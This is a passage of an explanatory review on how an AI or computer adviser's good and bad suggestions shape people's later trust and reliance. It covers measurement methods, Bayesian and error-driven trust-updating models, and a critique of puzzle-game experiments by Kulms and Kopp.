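# How good and bad suggestions from an AI partner change later trust and reliance

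## What trust and reliance mean, and how experiments measure them

Researchers in psychology and human-computer interaction study trust in automated advice. They ask when people follow a machine's suggestion, when they reject it, and how earlier suggestions affect their response to the next one. For example, a person solving a puzzle with a computer partner might make a move the partner suggests, find that it blocks the solution, and ignore the partner's next suggestion.

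The player may have ignored the second move because they saw that it was bad too, or because they had given up on the partner and would have ignored even a good move. Counting ignored suggestions alone cannot distinguish these cases. In the first, the player is using the partner sensibly, but in the second, they will go on refusing useful help.

The adviser is the program, robot or person that makes the suggestion. Suggestion quality is whether following the suggestion would help or harm the recipient's result. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the quality, for instance by programming the adviser to propose blocking moves. Outside the laboratory, it depends on the facts of the situation. In both settings, it does not depend on what the recipient thinks of the suggestion.

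### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour

*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's review of research on autopilots, plant controllers and similar systems, gives a widely used definition of trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. An older definition of trust between people, by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor that party. Lee and See prefer "attitude" to separate trust from the behaviour it influences. In their account, people form beliefs about a machine from experience with it, those beliefs influence their trust, and trust makes them more inclined to use the machine. Whether they do use it also depends on circumstances.

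Reliance is that final step, in which a person asks for a suggestion, follows it, or moves an answer towards it. Recent work also separates trust from reliance. For example, *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) defines trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability and reliance as acting on the other party's advice.

Experiments measure both self-reported trust and reliance. Self-reported trust is what people say on a rating scale. In *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025), participants rated how much they trusted the AI's advice on a seven-point scale. They rated their distrust separately, since a person can use a system and still double-check it. Some authors call reliance "behavioural trust" when they treat it as a sign of the attitude. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review, includes leaving an automatic system alone, accepting its recommendation, staking money on it and responding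 quickly to its alerts as behavioural trust. It uses "reliance" only for leaving the system alone and "compliance" for accepting a recommendation, so readers have to check which act each paper means by "reliance".

Calibration is the match between how much a person relies on an adviser and how accurate the adviser is. Lee and See define it for trust, but research on AI advice often applies it to behaviour. Over-reliance means following wrong suggestions, and under-reliance means rejecting right ones. These definitions are easy to apply, but Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that they mix up knowing how accurate the adviser generally is with telling its good suggestions from its bad ones. Suppose an adviser is right 90% of the time, the person is right 60% of the time, and the person cannot tell which suggestions are wrong.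 The person's best policy is to follow all of them, yet one suggestion in ten then counts as over-reliance. Guo and colleagues instead compare how often the person follows suggestions overall with how often an ideal decision-maker with the same information would, and call it over-reliance only when the person follows more often.

Trust ratings don't always match behaviour, because trust "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance, as Lee and See put it. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own ability also affect the choice. People may even rely on an adviser they distrust. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) distrusted AI answers, citing invented facts and weak mathematics, but relied on them heavily because asking an AI carries fewer social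 barriers than asking a human expert. Ratings and behaviour can differ, too, because a rating measures trust in an adviser in general, whereas each act of reliance concerns one suggestion. A person who trusts an adviser may still spot a mistake in one of its suggestions.

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both and found a low average correlation across people, so those who gave higher trust ratings did not necessarily depend on the automation more. In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. A fall in ratings after bad suggestions is therefore a poor guide to how far dependence has fallen. A recent experiment, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), found a stronger correlation between trust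 ratings and following the AI's recommendation (r = 0.425, equivalent to about 18% of the variation in agreement). The paper also reports negative correlations within its separate explanation conditions, between −0.17 and −0.35, which are hard to reconcile with the overall figure.

### The judge-adviser procedure

Most experiments on advice use some version of the judge-adviser procedure. The participant, or "judge", answers a question alone, sees the adviser's answer, and then answers again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI appropriately. In 20 of them, participants answered both before and after seeing the AI's advice.

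Participants answer once before seeing the adviser's suggestion so that researchers can separate reliance from coincidence. If a participant thinks the answer is A, the adviser also suggests A, and the participant submits A, researchers can't tell whether the suggestion had any effect. The simplest measure, the share of final answers that match the adviser's, still counts such cases as agreement. The switch rate excludes them by dividing the number of times a participant changes to the adviser's answer by the number of times the first answer and the suggestion disagreed. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives both formulas, which can give very different results. If a participant answers 20 questions, initially disagrees with the adviser on 8, and switches on 2 of those, final agreement is 14 out of 20, or 70%, while the switch rate is 2 out of 8, or 25%.

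On a question with two possible answers, a disagreement means that either the participant or the adviser is right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes the four results that can follow, shown here with the terms already introduced:

| First answer | Suggestion | Participant keeps the first answer | Participant switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
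| Wrong | Right | Under-reliance | Correct reliance on the adviser |

For numerical questions researchers use the weight of advice, which records how far an answer moved:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a participant guesses that a jar holds 40 coins, the adviser says 60, and the participant settles on 50. The weight is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 10 / 20 = 0.5, because the answer moved half the distance to the advice. A participant who stays at 40 scores 0, and one who moves to 60 scores 1. A final answer of 35 moves away from the advice and gives −0.25, while an answer of 70 goes past it and gives 1.5. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) cites an estimate that values below 0 or above 1 are uncommon, perhaps under 5% of cases.

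The score is undefined when the first answer equals the advice, and it becomes erratic when the two are close. A participant who starts at 58, receives advice of 60 and ends at 66 has a score of 4. Researchers usually cap the score at 1 to limit the effect of such extreme values, but Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, allowed values up to 5 to see when people's confidence rose above the level expressed in the advice.

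People typically move less than halfway towards an adviser's suggestion. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which pools 129 datasets with 17,296 participants, found that people moved on average 32%, 37% and 48% of the way towards advisers whose descriptions suggested low, neutral and high quality, respectively. A description alone can change reliance before the adviser has built a track record of right and wrong suggestions with the participant.

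An average weight of 0.4 can arise in more than one way. Ten people may each move 40% of the way toward the advice, or four may adopt it outright while six ignore it. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues separated these responses in more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall, but in some of the studies people declined the advice more often than they compromised. If the average falls after bad suggestions, it could therefore mean that everyone has become slightly more cautious or that a few people have stopped using the adviser altogether.

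Both scores assume one suggestion and one decision. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that this works well for a puzzle move but badly for a long conversation. A person talking to a chatbot may accept its argument but reject its recommendation, or adopt its framing of a problem without accepting any particular answer. Experimenters who study conversations often address this by asking a question with a fixed answer before and after the exchange.

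### Judging a suggestion and judging its source

Suppose one adviser is right 9 times in 10 and another 3 times in 10. A person works with both, accepting every right suggestion and rejecting every wrong one. The person therefore adopts 90% of the first adviser's suggestions and 30% of the second's. Trust plays no part in this difference, because the person would have made the same choices without knowing which adviser made each suggestion. A researcher who used adoption to measure trust could easily conclude, wrongly, that people trust accurate advisers three times as much.

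The problem does not depend on perfect judgement. Let q be the share of an adviser's suggestions that are right, a the chance that the person accepts a right suggestion, and b the chance that the person accepts a wrong one. Then

adoption = q × a + (1 − q) × b

Suppose a person treats both advisers identically, accepting 80% of right suggestions (a = 0.8) and 40% of wrong ones (b = 0.4). The person still adopts 76% of the better adviser's suggestions and 52% of the worse one's. Whenever people can partly tell right suggestions from wrong ones, they will accept more of the better adviser's suggestions even if they trust both advisers equally. The switch rate, which counts only disagreements, has the same problem, because the better adviser will usually be right in more of those too.

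People also don't necessarily show good judgement when they follow an AI as often as it is right. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right in two cases out of three and a person who follows it in two cases out of three. If the person overrides the one wrong recommendation, all three final decisions are right. If the person overrides one of the right ones, only one final decision is right. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate what people lose by following an adviser too often or too rarely separately from what they lose by following it on the wrong occasions.

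Reporting acceptance of right and wrong suggestions separately, as estimates of a and b, is an improvement, but the results can still be hard to interpret. If one adviser's errors are glaring and another's are subtle, b will differ between them for reasons unrelated to trust. An average over a whole session also includes the early suggestions, which people saw before the adviser had a track record.

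A cleaner method is to give people different track records and then the same test. Suppose an experimenter randomly assigns 200 participants to two groups of 100. Over ten rounds, one group receives nine right suggestions and the other receives three. In the eleventh round, everyone faces the same problem and receives the same suggestion, called the test suggestion. If 70 people in the first group follow it and 45 in the second do, the track record must have produced the gap of 25 percentage points, because both groups saw the same suggestion. The test suggestion can differ from person to person as long as it is comparable across the groups. For example, in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ended a series of conversations with a language model on a question where the model disagreed with every participant, whatever its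 earlier record.

The test works only if the suggestion is hard to judge at a glance. Nearly everyone will reject a plainly absurd move and accept a plainly right one, so the AI's track record can have little effect on those decisions. Participants also need to learn whether the earlier suggestions were good or bad, either from the results or from feedback, which means being told or shown the correct answer after a decision.

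Even a well-chosen test suggestion measures reliance, which the adviser's track record may have changed for reasons other than trust in that adviser. Ten rounds with a poor partner might make a player more careful about all advice, or better at the puzzle. An experimenter could check by having an unfamiliar adviser give the test suggestion to some of the participants. If they resist it as much as the participants who hear it from the original adviser, that adviser's reputation does not explain the resistance.

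The reverse experiment keeps the suggestions the same and changes their stated source. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave two groups identical advice, telling one group that it came from an AI and the other that it came from people. The label affected how often participants changed their answers, but had little effect on how they used the advice once they had decided to use it.

To study track record and source together, experimenters vary the two independently, and the simplest arrangement is a 2 by 2 design. Puzzle-game experiments have combined suggestion quality with the partner's body in this way. Suppose the question is whether a face on the screen makes people more forgiving. The experimenter needs four groups, one for each combination, and might find these rates of following the test suggestion (the numbers are invented):

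| Track record | Text only | Face on screen |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly good suggestions | 70% | 75% |
| Mostly bad suggestions | 40% | 60% |

Bad suggestions lowered the figure for the text-only adviser by 30 percentage points and the figure for the adviser with a face by 15. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of the other. If the experimenter had run only two groups, a helpful adviser with a face and an unhelpful one without, the results would have been 75% and 40%, and the experimenter could not have told how much of the gap came from the suggestions and how much from the face.

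## Formal models of how far one bad suggestion should lower reliance

If bad suggestions cut reliance by 30 percentage points in an experiment, we can tell whether people overreacted only if we know how far reliance should have fallen. Probability theory offers a way to work this out. We start with what a person believes about an adviser's accuracy and calculate how much each right or wrong suggestion should change that belief.

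### Counting successes and failures

Assume that an adviser is right with some fixed probability p, which the person doesn't know. The person considers some values of p likelier than others, and researchers often describe this belief with a Beta distribution. Its density is proportional to

p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1)

where α works like a count of successes and β like a count of failures. The person's best estimate is the average of the distribution:

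expected accuracy = α / (α + β)

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability given new evidence, here means adding 1 to α after a right suggestion and 1 to β after a wrong one. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) explain in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* that these counts can include imagined successes and failures. For example, someone who has never used an adviser but expects it to be good might start with 8 imagined successes and 2 failures.

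That person expects an accuracy of 0.80. The table shows how one failure changes that estimate, and how the result differs if the person counts the failure three times or bases the initial estimate on ten times as much experience.

| Successes and failures in mind | Weight of the new failure | Expected accuracy after it | Successes needed to return to 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 2 | 1 | 8/11, about 0.73 | 4 |
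| 8 and 2 | 3 | 8/13, about 0.62 | 12 |
| 80 and 20 | 1 | 80/101, about 0.79 | 4 |

The person with 100 cases in mind barely lowers the estimate after the failure, but needs the same four successes to recover because each success also moves the estimate very little. In general, a person who gives a failure weight w needs w × α/β successes to return to the earlier estimate.

Counting failures three times also has a lasting effect. If an adviser is right with probability r, and the person gives successes the weight w_s and failures the weight w_f, the estimate eventually settles at

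r × w_s / (r × w_s + (1 − r) × w_f)

If someone counts each failure three times, their estimate of an adviser who is right 80% of the time will settle at 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6), or about 57%, and more experience won't correct the mistake. They may have good reason to fear errors more than they value successes, for instance if an error could injure a patient. That justifies requiring higher accuracy before following the adviser, but it doesn't change how often the adviser is right.

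### From belief to reliance

Suppose the user is right 70% of the time alone and cannot tell which suggestions are wrong. The user then does best by following the adviser whenever its expected accuracy is above 0.70. If the user weights failures and successes equally, the estimate after one failure is 0.73, and the user still follows every suggestion. If the user gives failures triple weight, the estimate is 0.62, and the user follows none. This difference of 11 percentage points switches the user from always relying on the adviser to never doing so, while a larger fall, from 0.95 to 0.75, would not change the user's observable behavior.

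People are usually less abrupt. Boorman, O'Doherty and colleagues (2013), in *The Behavioral and Neural Mechanisms Underlying the Tracking of Expertise*, had 25 participants bet for or against people and algorithms that forecast whether an imaginary asset would rise or fall. A correct bet won a dollar and an incorrect one lost a dollar, so the sensible threshold was 0.5. The researchers described the bets with a softer rule:

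chance of betting for the adviser = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (expected accuracy − 0.5)))

A larger k means a sharper switch at the threshold. The average fitted k in the best model was 4.45. With that value, a person who expects the adviser to be right with probability 0.80 bets for the adviser 79% of the time. One bad suggestion lowers this somewhat, to 73% (expected accuracy 8/11), or to 63% (8/13) if the person counts it three times.

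A user who has a sense of when they are likely to be wrong can do better by relying on the adviser when unsure than by applying any single threshold. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, calculated the best possible use of advice on each trial, given the participant's and the adviser's confidence. The 89 participants judged the direction of moving dots with seven artificial advisers. Participants adapted to each adviser's quality but gave their own judgements too much weight, which hurt their performance most with the better advisers. Telling them the advisers' characteristics and their own did not remove these errors, so someone can hold an accurate belief about an adviser and still rely on it too little.

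### When one error should cost a lot

The Beta calculation implies that a single error should matter little to a user with reasonable experience of the adviser, but only because it assumes that the adviser's accuracy could lie anywhere along a continuous range. Often the user instead needs to work out whether something has gone wrong with the machine.

Suppose a user is 90% sure that a machine is sound, in which case it is right 99% of the time, and 10% sure that it is broken and right 50% of the time. The expected accuracy is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.94. Then the machine makes an error. A sound machine would produce one with probability 0.01 and a broken one with probability 0.5, so

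chance that it is broken = (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.050 / 0.059, or about 0.85

The expected accuracy is now 0.15 × 0.99 + 0.85 × 0.5, or about 0.57. One error has lowered it by 37 percentage points, without any mistake in the user's reasoning. If the user had instead held the same initial estimate of 0.94 as a Beta belief worth ten observations, it would have fallen only to about 0.86.

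Recovery can also be quick. Each correct suggestion nearly doubles the odds that the machine is sound, since a sound machine is correct almost twice as often as a broken one. Two successes bring the expected accuracy back to just above 0.70, and six bring it above 0.94. A second error immediately after the first would make it almost certain that the machine was broken.

An adviser's accuracy may also change over time. *Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning* uses a model in which people estimate both how accurate an adviser is and how quickly that accuracy shifts. Some of the human advisers in its experiment gave helpful advice at first and misleading advice later. Someone who suspects such a change should give the latest error more weight than the adviser's earlier record. A steep fall in reliance is therefore weak evidence of irrationality unless the experimenter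 knows what participants thought could be wrong with the adviser.

### How giving up on an adviser preserves a bad impression

So far, the user has kept seeing suggestions. If the user whose estimate fell to 0.62 instead stops opening the program, the count stays at 8 successes and 5 failures, because the user never sees the successes that would raise the estimate. If the adviser is right 80% of the time and the user 70%, the user is 10 percentage points less likely to be right on each later decision than if they had followed the adviser. By contrast, someone who overrates a poor adviser tends to correct the mistake, because they keep consulting it and soon see it fail.

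Weighting failures more heavily than successes makes the trap more likely. Suppose the same user has 8 successes and 2 failures in mind, and the adviser is right 80% of the time. With equal weights, the user quits within the next two suggestions only if both are wrong, which has a probability of 4%. If failures count triple, one error is enough, and the probability of quitting rises to 36%.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect and used it to explain why people and organisations can seem averse to risk and change. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, showed that the effect can occur even if the learner doesn't quit altogether. In his example, an option pays zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the first results average above zero,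 but only once more if they average below. If the first two results average +1, the overall average shrinks to 2/12, on average, after the ten extra tries. If they average −1, it shrinks only to −2/3 after the one extra try. Across all learners, the final average is −0.141 rather than the true zero, and about 59% end up with a negative impression of the option.

Denrell proved that a version of the result holds even for ideal Bayesian learners, who update their beliefs without error, when payoffs and starting beliefs are normally distributed. If these learners sample more after a good start, most of them end up with estimates below the true average of the options they might have met. A minority end up with estimates far enough above it that beliefs are still correct on average.

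Boorman and colleagues showed participants every forecast and its outcome whichever way they bet, so a participant who had lost faith in an adviser kept receiving evidence about it. The judge-adviser procedure also normally presents a suggestion on every question. Because participants in these designs can't fully cut themselves off from evidence about an adviser, the experiments may understate how long a bad impression lasts when people are free to stop looking at the suggestions.

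### Models fitted to people's trust

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, tested the Beta model on 39 people who searched for threats with the help of four simulated drones. The participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. In the model, trust after trial i is the average of a Beta distribution:

trust_i = α_i / (α_i + β_i)

A success adds w_s to α and a failure adds w_f to β. The researchers estimated both weights and the starting values of α and β for each person. Failures generally carried more weight than successes.

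The researchers tested the model by giving it a participant's first ten trust ratings and every tenth rating after that, then having it predict the rest from the drones' record. Its typical error (root mean square) was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models that the researchers had simplified to use the same information. The error fell to 0.059 when the model received a rating every 2 trials and rose to 0.085 when it received one every 25. The model worked for most people but not all. Some participants' ratings swung up and down in ways the drones' record didn't explain, and four people reported very low trust almost throughout.

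Other researchers have measured the asymmetry directly from changes in trust ratings. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) asked 75 people to pick out pictures they had seen before, with advice from a program that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. After each of 40 trials, participants learned whether their final answer was correct and rated their trust from 0 to 100.

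| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Wrong advice lowered trust roughly three times as much as right advice raised it. This ratio can arise even when people weigh successes and failures equally, so it doesn't show that they weigh failures three times as heavily. Someone with equal weights and an estimate of 0.75 loses three times as much after a failure as they gain after a success, because the estimate has more room to fall than to rise. Likewise, in a session with 32 right suggestions and 8 wrong ones, ratings that end where they began must have fallen four times as much per error as they rose per success.

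A linear model in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), fitted to people watching a robot clear a table, has a similar pattern. Each possible outcome has its own coefficients a and b, and

next trust = a × current trust + b + random variation

When trust was higher, a failure lowered it more and a success raised it less. The weights that Guo and Yang estimated are therefore better evidence for unequal weighting, since their model already allows for how far trust can fall. One result from Yang and colleagues also counts against a simple count that weights successes and failures equally. Such a count should produce a wider gap between losses and gains for more reliable programs, but they found no significant effect of reliability on the size of the changes.

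The main alternative to counting is an error-driven rule, which psychologists know as the Rescorla–Wagner rule:

new trust = old trust + learning rate × (outcome − old trust)

Each update moves trust toward the latest outcome, scored 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, by a fraction called the learning rate. With trust at 0.80 and a learning rate of 0.1, a failure lowers trust to 0.72. The Beta count with equal weights follows the same formula, but its learning rate is 1 / (α + β + 1), which shrinks as outcomes accumulate. With a constant rate, the hundredth suggestion can move trust as much as the first, and the influence of older outcomes fades. Designers can adapt such rules to use other information. For example, a rule in *Adjust for Trust* (2025) multiplies each success or failure by the AI's stated confidence, so an error made with high confidence lowers estimated trust more than one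 made with low confidence.

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, fitted an error-driven model to 200 people who judged, over 50 trials, whether an AI's answer was right. The participants had nothing to go on except the AI's stated confidence, c, and feedback after each trial. The model turns that confidence into a perceived accuracy, v:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is baseline trust and w is how much weight the person gives the AI's confidence. Both change after every trial in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected outcomes, with separate learning rates for when the AI was right and when it was wrong. The model matched 75% of participants' decisions, compared with 50% for guessing.

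Li and Steyvers report learning rates that are hard to reconcile with a general rule that failures change trust more than successes do. When the AI was overconfident, baseline trust had a learning rate of 0.46 after errors and 0.29 after successes. When it was underconfident, the rates were 0.14 after errors and 0.51 after successes. The AI was right half the time in both conditions. They conclude that people learn most from whichever outcome is most informative about the AI. If so, a failure weight estimated with one adviser may not apply to another.

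Optimistic expectations can also reduce how much an error lowers reliance. In *Unrealistic Optimism in Advice Taking* (Leong and Zaki, 2017), 26 participants repeatedly bet on financial advisers who were right 75%, 50% or 25% of the time, and did so more often than the advisers' records justified. The model that closely matched their bets started with optimistic expectations and gave extra weight to outcomes that confirmed them, which amounts to treating a trusted adviser's error as bad luck. The optimism disappeared in a later experiment where participants were given accurate expectations at the start. The advisers had human faces, so the difference from the drone results may be partly due to the type of adviser.

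It can be hard to tell from behaviour whether people follow a counting rule or an error-driven rule. Boorman and colleagues compared both, and the closest error-driven rule fitted the bets very slightly better than a Beta count. They still preferred the count because it needed one adjustable parameter per person instead of two, and the scoring method penalises extra parameters.

### What the models leave out

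In the basic Beta model, every error has the same effect. But in data collected by Yang and colleagues, wrong advice lowered ratings by 5.0 points when it led people to abandon a right answer and by 3.7 when they had ignored it, a statistically significant difference. A model that only counts errors will miss this difference, as well as any difference between trivial and disastrous errors.

People also learn from others how far to trust a machine. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *TIP*, had 15 pairs of people work with two drones and tell each other how much they trusted them. Their extended Beta model moves a person's trust towards the teammate's rating, by an amount that depends on how much the person trusts the teammate. Adding this adjustment reduced the model's error from 0.085 to 0.057 for the more accurate drone and from 0.107 to 0.082 for the other. They measured the errors on the same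 ratings they used to fit the model, so part of the gain may come from its two extra adjustable numbers.

Most of these models predict ratings, which can change without any change in behaviour. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) instead treated trust as a hidden state and estimated it from people's choices between letting a robot deliver on its own and steering it themselves. The estimates corresponded to the participants' trust ratings. Some reliance may not depend on the adviser's record. *Disentangling the contribution of individual and social learning processes* used a card-choice task, and its best model added a bonus to the recommended card regardless of the adviser's past performance, on top of what participants had learned about following advice. Under that model, bad suggestions would reduce only the learned part of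 reliance.

The largest omission is errors that go unnoticed. Guo and Yang assume that the person learns at once whether each suggestion was right, and Li and Steyvers gave feedback after every trial. Outside the laboratory, as Jones and colleagues point out, the answer may come late or never. Suppose a person notices a share d of an adviser's errors and takes the rest for successes. The adviser then appears to have an accuracy of

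1 − d × (1 − r)

An adviser who is right 80% of the time appears 80% accurate if the person notices every error (d = 1). An adviser who is right only 60% of the time appears 90% accurate if the person notices just a quarter of the errors (d = 0.25). A person could therefore apply Bayes' rule correctly to what they saw and still prefer the worse adviser.

People can also lower their estimate of a partner's accuracy after a correct suggestion if they disagreed with it at first. In the best-fitting model from Boorman and colleagues, participants updated their belief about a forecaster's accuracy twice per trial, first according to whether they agreed with the forecast and then according to whether it came true. Someone who has counted 8 successes and 2 failures expects an accuracy of 0.80. If they disagree with the next forecast and it comes true, they add one failure and one success, and expected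 accuracy falls to 9/12, or 0.75.

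## Puzzle-game experiments that vary suggestion quality and the agent's body

Philipp Kulms and Stefan Kopp, of Bielefeld University, studied trust with a cooperative version of Tetris in which a person and a computer take turns placing blocks on a shared board. In one experiment they varied the quality of the computer's suggestions and whether it appeared as a character on screen. In two others they varied how well and how selfishly the computer played, and how human the partner was.

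Kulms, Mattar and Kopp introduced the game in *An Interaction Game Framework for the Investigation of Human–Agent Cooperation* as an alternative to the prisoner's dilemma and similar games, in which players only choose whether to cooperate. Those games can't represent a partner who wants to help but lacks the skill. The puzzle game can, and it can also represent a partner who is skilled but selfish. Blocks do not fall by themselves and full rows stay on the board, so a badly placed block leaves a permanent gap.

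### Nine offers of the best or the worst move

In *The effect of embodiment and competence on trust and cooperation*, Kulms and Kopp had 55 people each play three games, with goals of four, five and six complete rows. In each round, the computer took one of two blocks and left the other for the participant. Each completed row earned both players 100 points, and reaching the goal doubled both scores, so the computer had nothing to gain by misleading the participant.

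About half the participants played with Sam, a character who stood beside the board, blinking and breathing but not gesturing. The experimenters introduced Sam as a virtual person. The other participants played with "a computer" and saw no character.

Three times per game, the partner, Sam, offered to suggest where the participant should put their block, asking, for example, "I think I know a solution, should I show you?" The participant clicked a button to accept or decline. If they accepted, a light blue block showed the suggested position, and they could place their own block there or somewhere else. A program calculated which placements would leave the fewest empty squares. Half the participants always received the most efficient placement, and the other half always received the least efficient one.

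This two-step offer separates asking for a suggestion from adopting it. Each of the nine offers could end in one of three ways:

| Average number of offers, out of nine | Good suggestions | Bad suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Viewed and declined | 0.85 | 4.93 |
| Viewed and adopted | 4.44 | 0.85 |
| Viewed in total | 5.3 | 5.8 |

Kulms and Kopp print the two averages for declined suggestions in a confusing order, but 4.93 cannot be the average for people with good suggestions. Those people adopted 4.44 on average, so declining 4.93 would mean they viewed 9.37 suggestions when they were offered only nine. The figures for total views (adopted plus declined) and ignored offers (nine minus total views) are calculated from the other two rows.

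Participants did not ask for suggestions less often when the suggestions were bad, but they adopted far fewer of them. On average, they adopted 84% of the good suggestions they looked at and 15% of the bad ones. The differences in adopting and declining were both statistically significant (p < 0.001).

The averages also offer partial evidence that seeing one terrible suggestion did not generally stop people from looking at more. Participants typically asked for their first suggestion at the first or second offer, which left seven or eight more offers. Those who received bad suggestions viewed almost five of these.

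However, viewing a suggestion took only a click, so participants who thought the partner was useless might still have looked out of curiosity. The totals could also hide a decline. Someone who viewed the first six suggestions and then stopped looking would have the same total as someone who viewed two out of three in every game. Kulms and Kopp plotted the responses to each successive offer, but they did not report a test of whether requests fell over time.

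### Did people reject the moves or the partner?

Kulms and Kopp treat adoption as a behavioural measure of trust. But participants saw each suggestion before deciding whether to adopt it, and a placement that leaves holes in a row is easy to recognise as bad. They adopted 84% of the good suggestions and 15% of the bad ones, and this difference may come entirely from judging each suggestion well rather than from trusting the agent.

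Some of the adoption may also have been coincidence, because participants did not choose a placement before seeing the suggestion. Kulms, Mattar and Kopp had noticed a similar problem with recommended blocks when they introduced the game. With placements, coincidence inflates the measured effect of suggestion quality. Suppose a participant looks at every suggestion but ignores them all, and chooses the best placement 60% of the time and the worst one 2% of the time. If the experimenters count a match as adoption, they will record 60% adoption of good suggestions and 2% of bad ones, although the suggestions had no influence.

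Ignoring an offer is better evidence of lost trust than declining a suggestion, because the participant has to decide before seeing the suggestion. Kulms and Kopp similarly propose that a person who asks and then declines still wants to evaluate the partner's competence, while a person who stops asking may have concluded that the partner has nothing to add. By that standard, the bad suggestions did little damage to trust, since participants ignored slightly fewer offers of bad suggestions than of good ones. But a participant may also ignore an offer because they are doing well and don't want help from anyone.

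Participants did think less of the partner after bad suggestions. On five-point questionnaire scales, they rated its competence at 3.29 after good suggestions and 2.33 after bad ones, and its trustworthiness at 3.35 and 2.60. The trustworthiness scale included words such as "honest" and "well-intentioned", so the bad suggestions affected how people saw the partner's character as well as its skill. People seem to have formed a low opinion of the partner but kept looking at its suggestions, which is reasonable when looking carries no penalty and bad suggestions are easy to spot.

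Participants also had little reason to think the suggestions mattered much. Neither the number of suggestions they requested or adopted nor the quality of those suggestions significantly affected whether the pair reached its goal. Kulms and Kopp conclude that how the two partners played was more important.

The bad partner was also strange because it proposed the worst available placement every time. An unskilled player who suggested moves at random would sometimes hit on a good one. Participants may have decided that the partner was broken, or even working against them, and people may respond differently to an adviser who is merely unreliable. Because a good suggestion never followed the bad ones, the experiment can't show whether these participants would have turned down useful help. Giving everyone the same plausible but hard-to-judge placement at the ninth offer would have helped to test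 this.

### What Sam's body changed

Kulms and Kopp conclude that giving an agent a body makes people more willing to trust and cooperate with it at first, but that this effect fades and the agent's competence becomes more important. Their evidence supports part of this conclusion.

Participants who played with Sam asked for their first suggestion earlier, on average at offer 1.21 compared with 1.81 for those who played with the plain computer (p < 0.05). Suggestion quality could not have affected this timing, because participants could not know whether the suggestions were good or bad before their first request. The gap is just over half an offer, though, and the timing varied much more among people with the plain computer (a standard deviation of 1.17 compared with 0.50), so a few people who asked late could account for much of the gap.

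Over the whole session, participants ignored on average 2.96 of Sam's offers and 4.04 of the plain computer's, a difference that was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.08). In their discussion, Kulms and Kopp also say the body increased early adoption of suggestions, but none of their reported tests shows this. The significant result concerns asking, and a person can ask out of curiosity about an on-screen character without being more willing to follow its suggestions.

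The claim that the effect wears off is also untested. To test it, the researchers would need to compare the difference between Sam and the computer in early offers with the difference in later ones. They instead compared a measure taken at the start with totals for the whole session, so the body's influence may have faded or stayed small throughout.

Kulms and Kopp also did not report an interaction between body and suggestion quality, which would show that a face makes people more forgiving of bad suggestions. The experiment was too small to rule one out. It had 13 or 14 people in each of the four groups. Given the spread in adoption that they report, a rough calculation suggests that the experiment would have had an 80% chance of detecting an interaction only if Sam's presence had shrunk or widened the effect of quality by at least about 2.4 adopted suggestions, which is two-thirds of the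 whole effect of 3.6.

It is also unclear which aspect of Sam made people ask sooner. Sam had a face and a name, was introduced as a virtual person, and phrased offers in the first person. The plain computer had none of these features, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the body from that of the other features.

Kulms and Kopp suggest that designers could show a virtual agent only when needed, and put critical decisions early in an interaction to use the extra trust. The second idea is risky because users know least at the start about whether the agent's suggestions are good, and they can't judge that from its face.

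### Judging a computer's intentions as well as its skill

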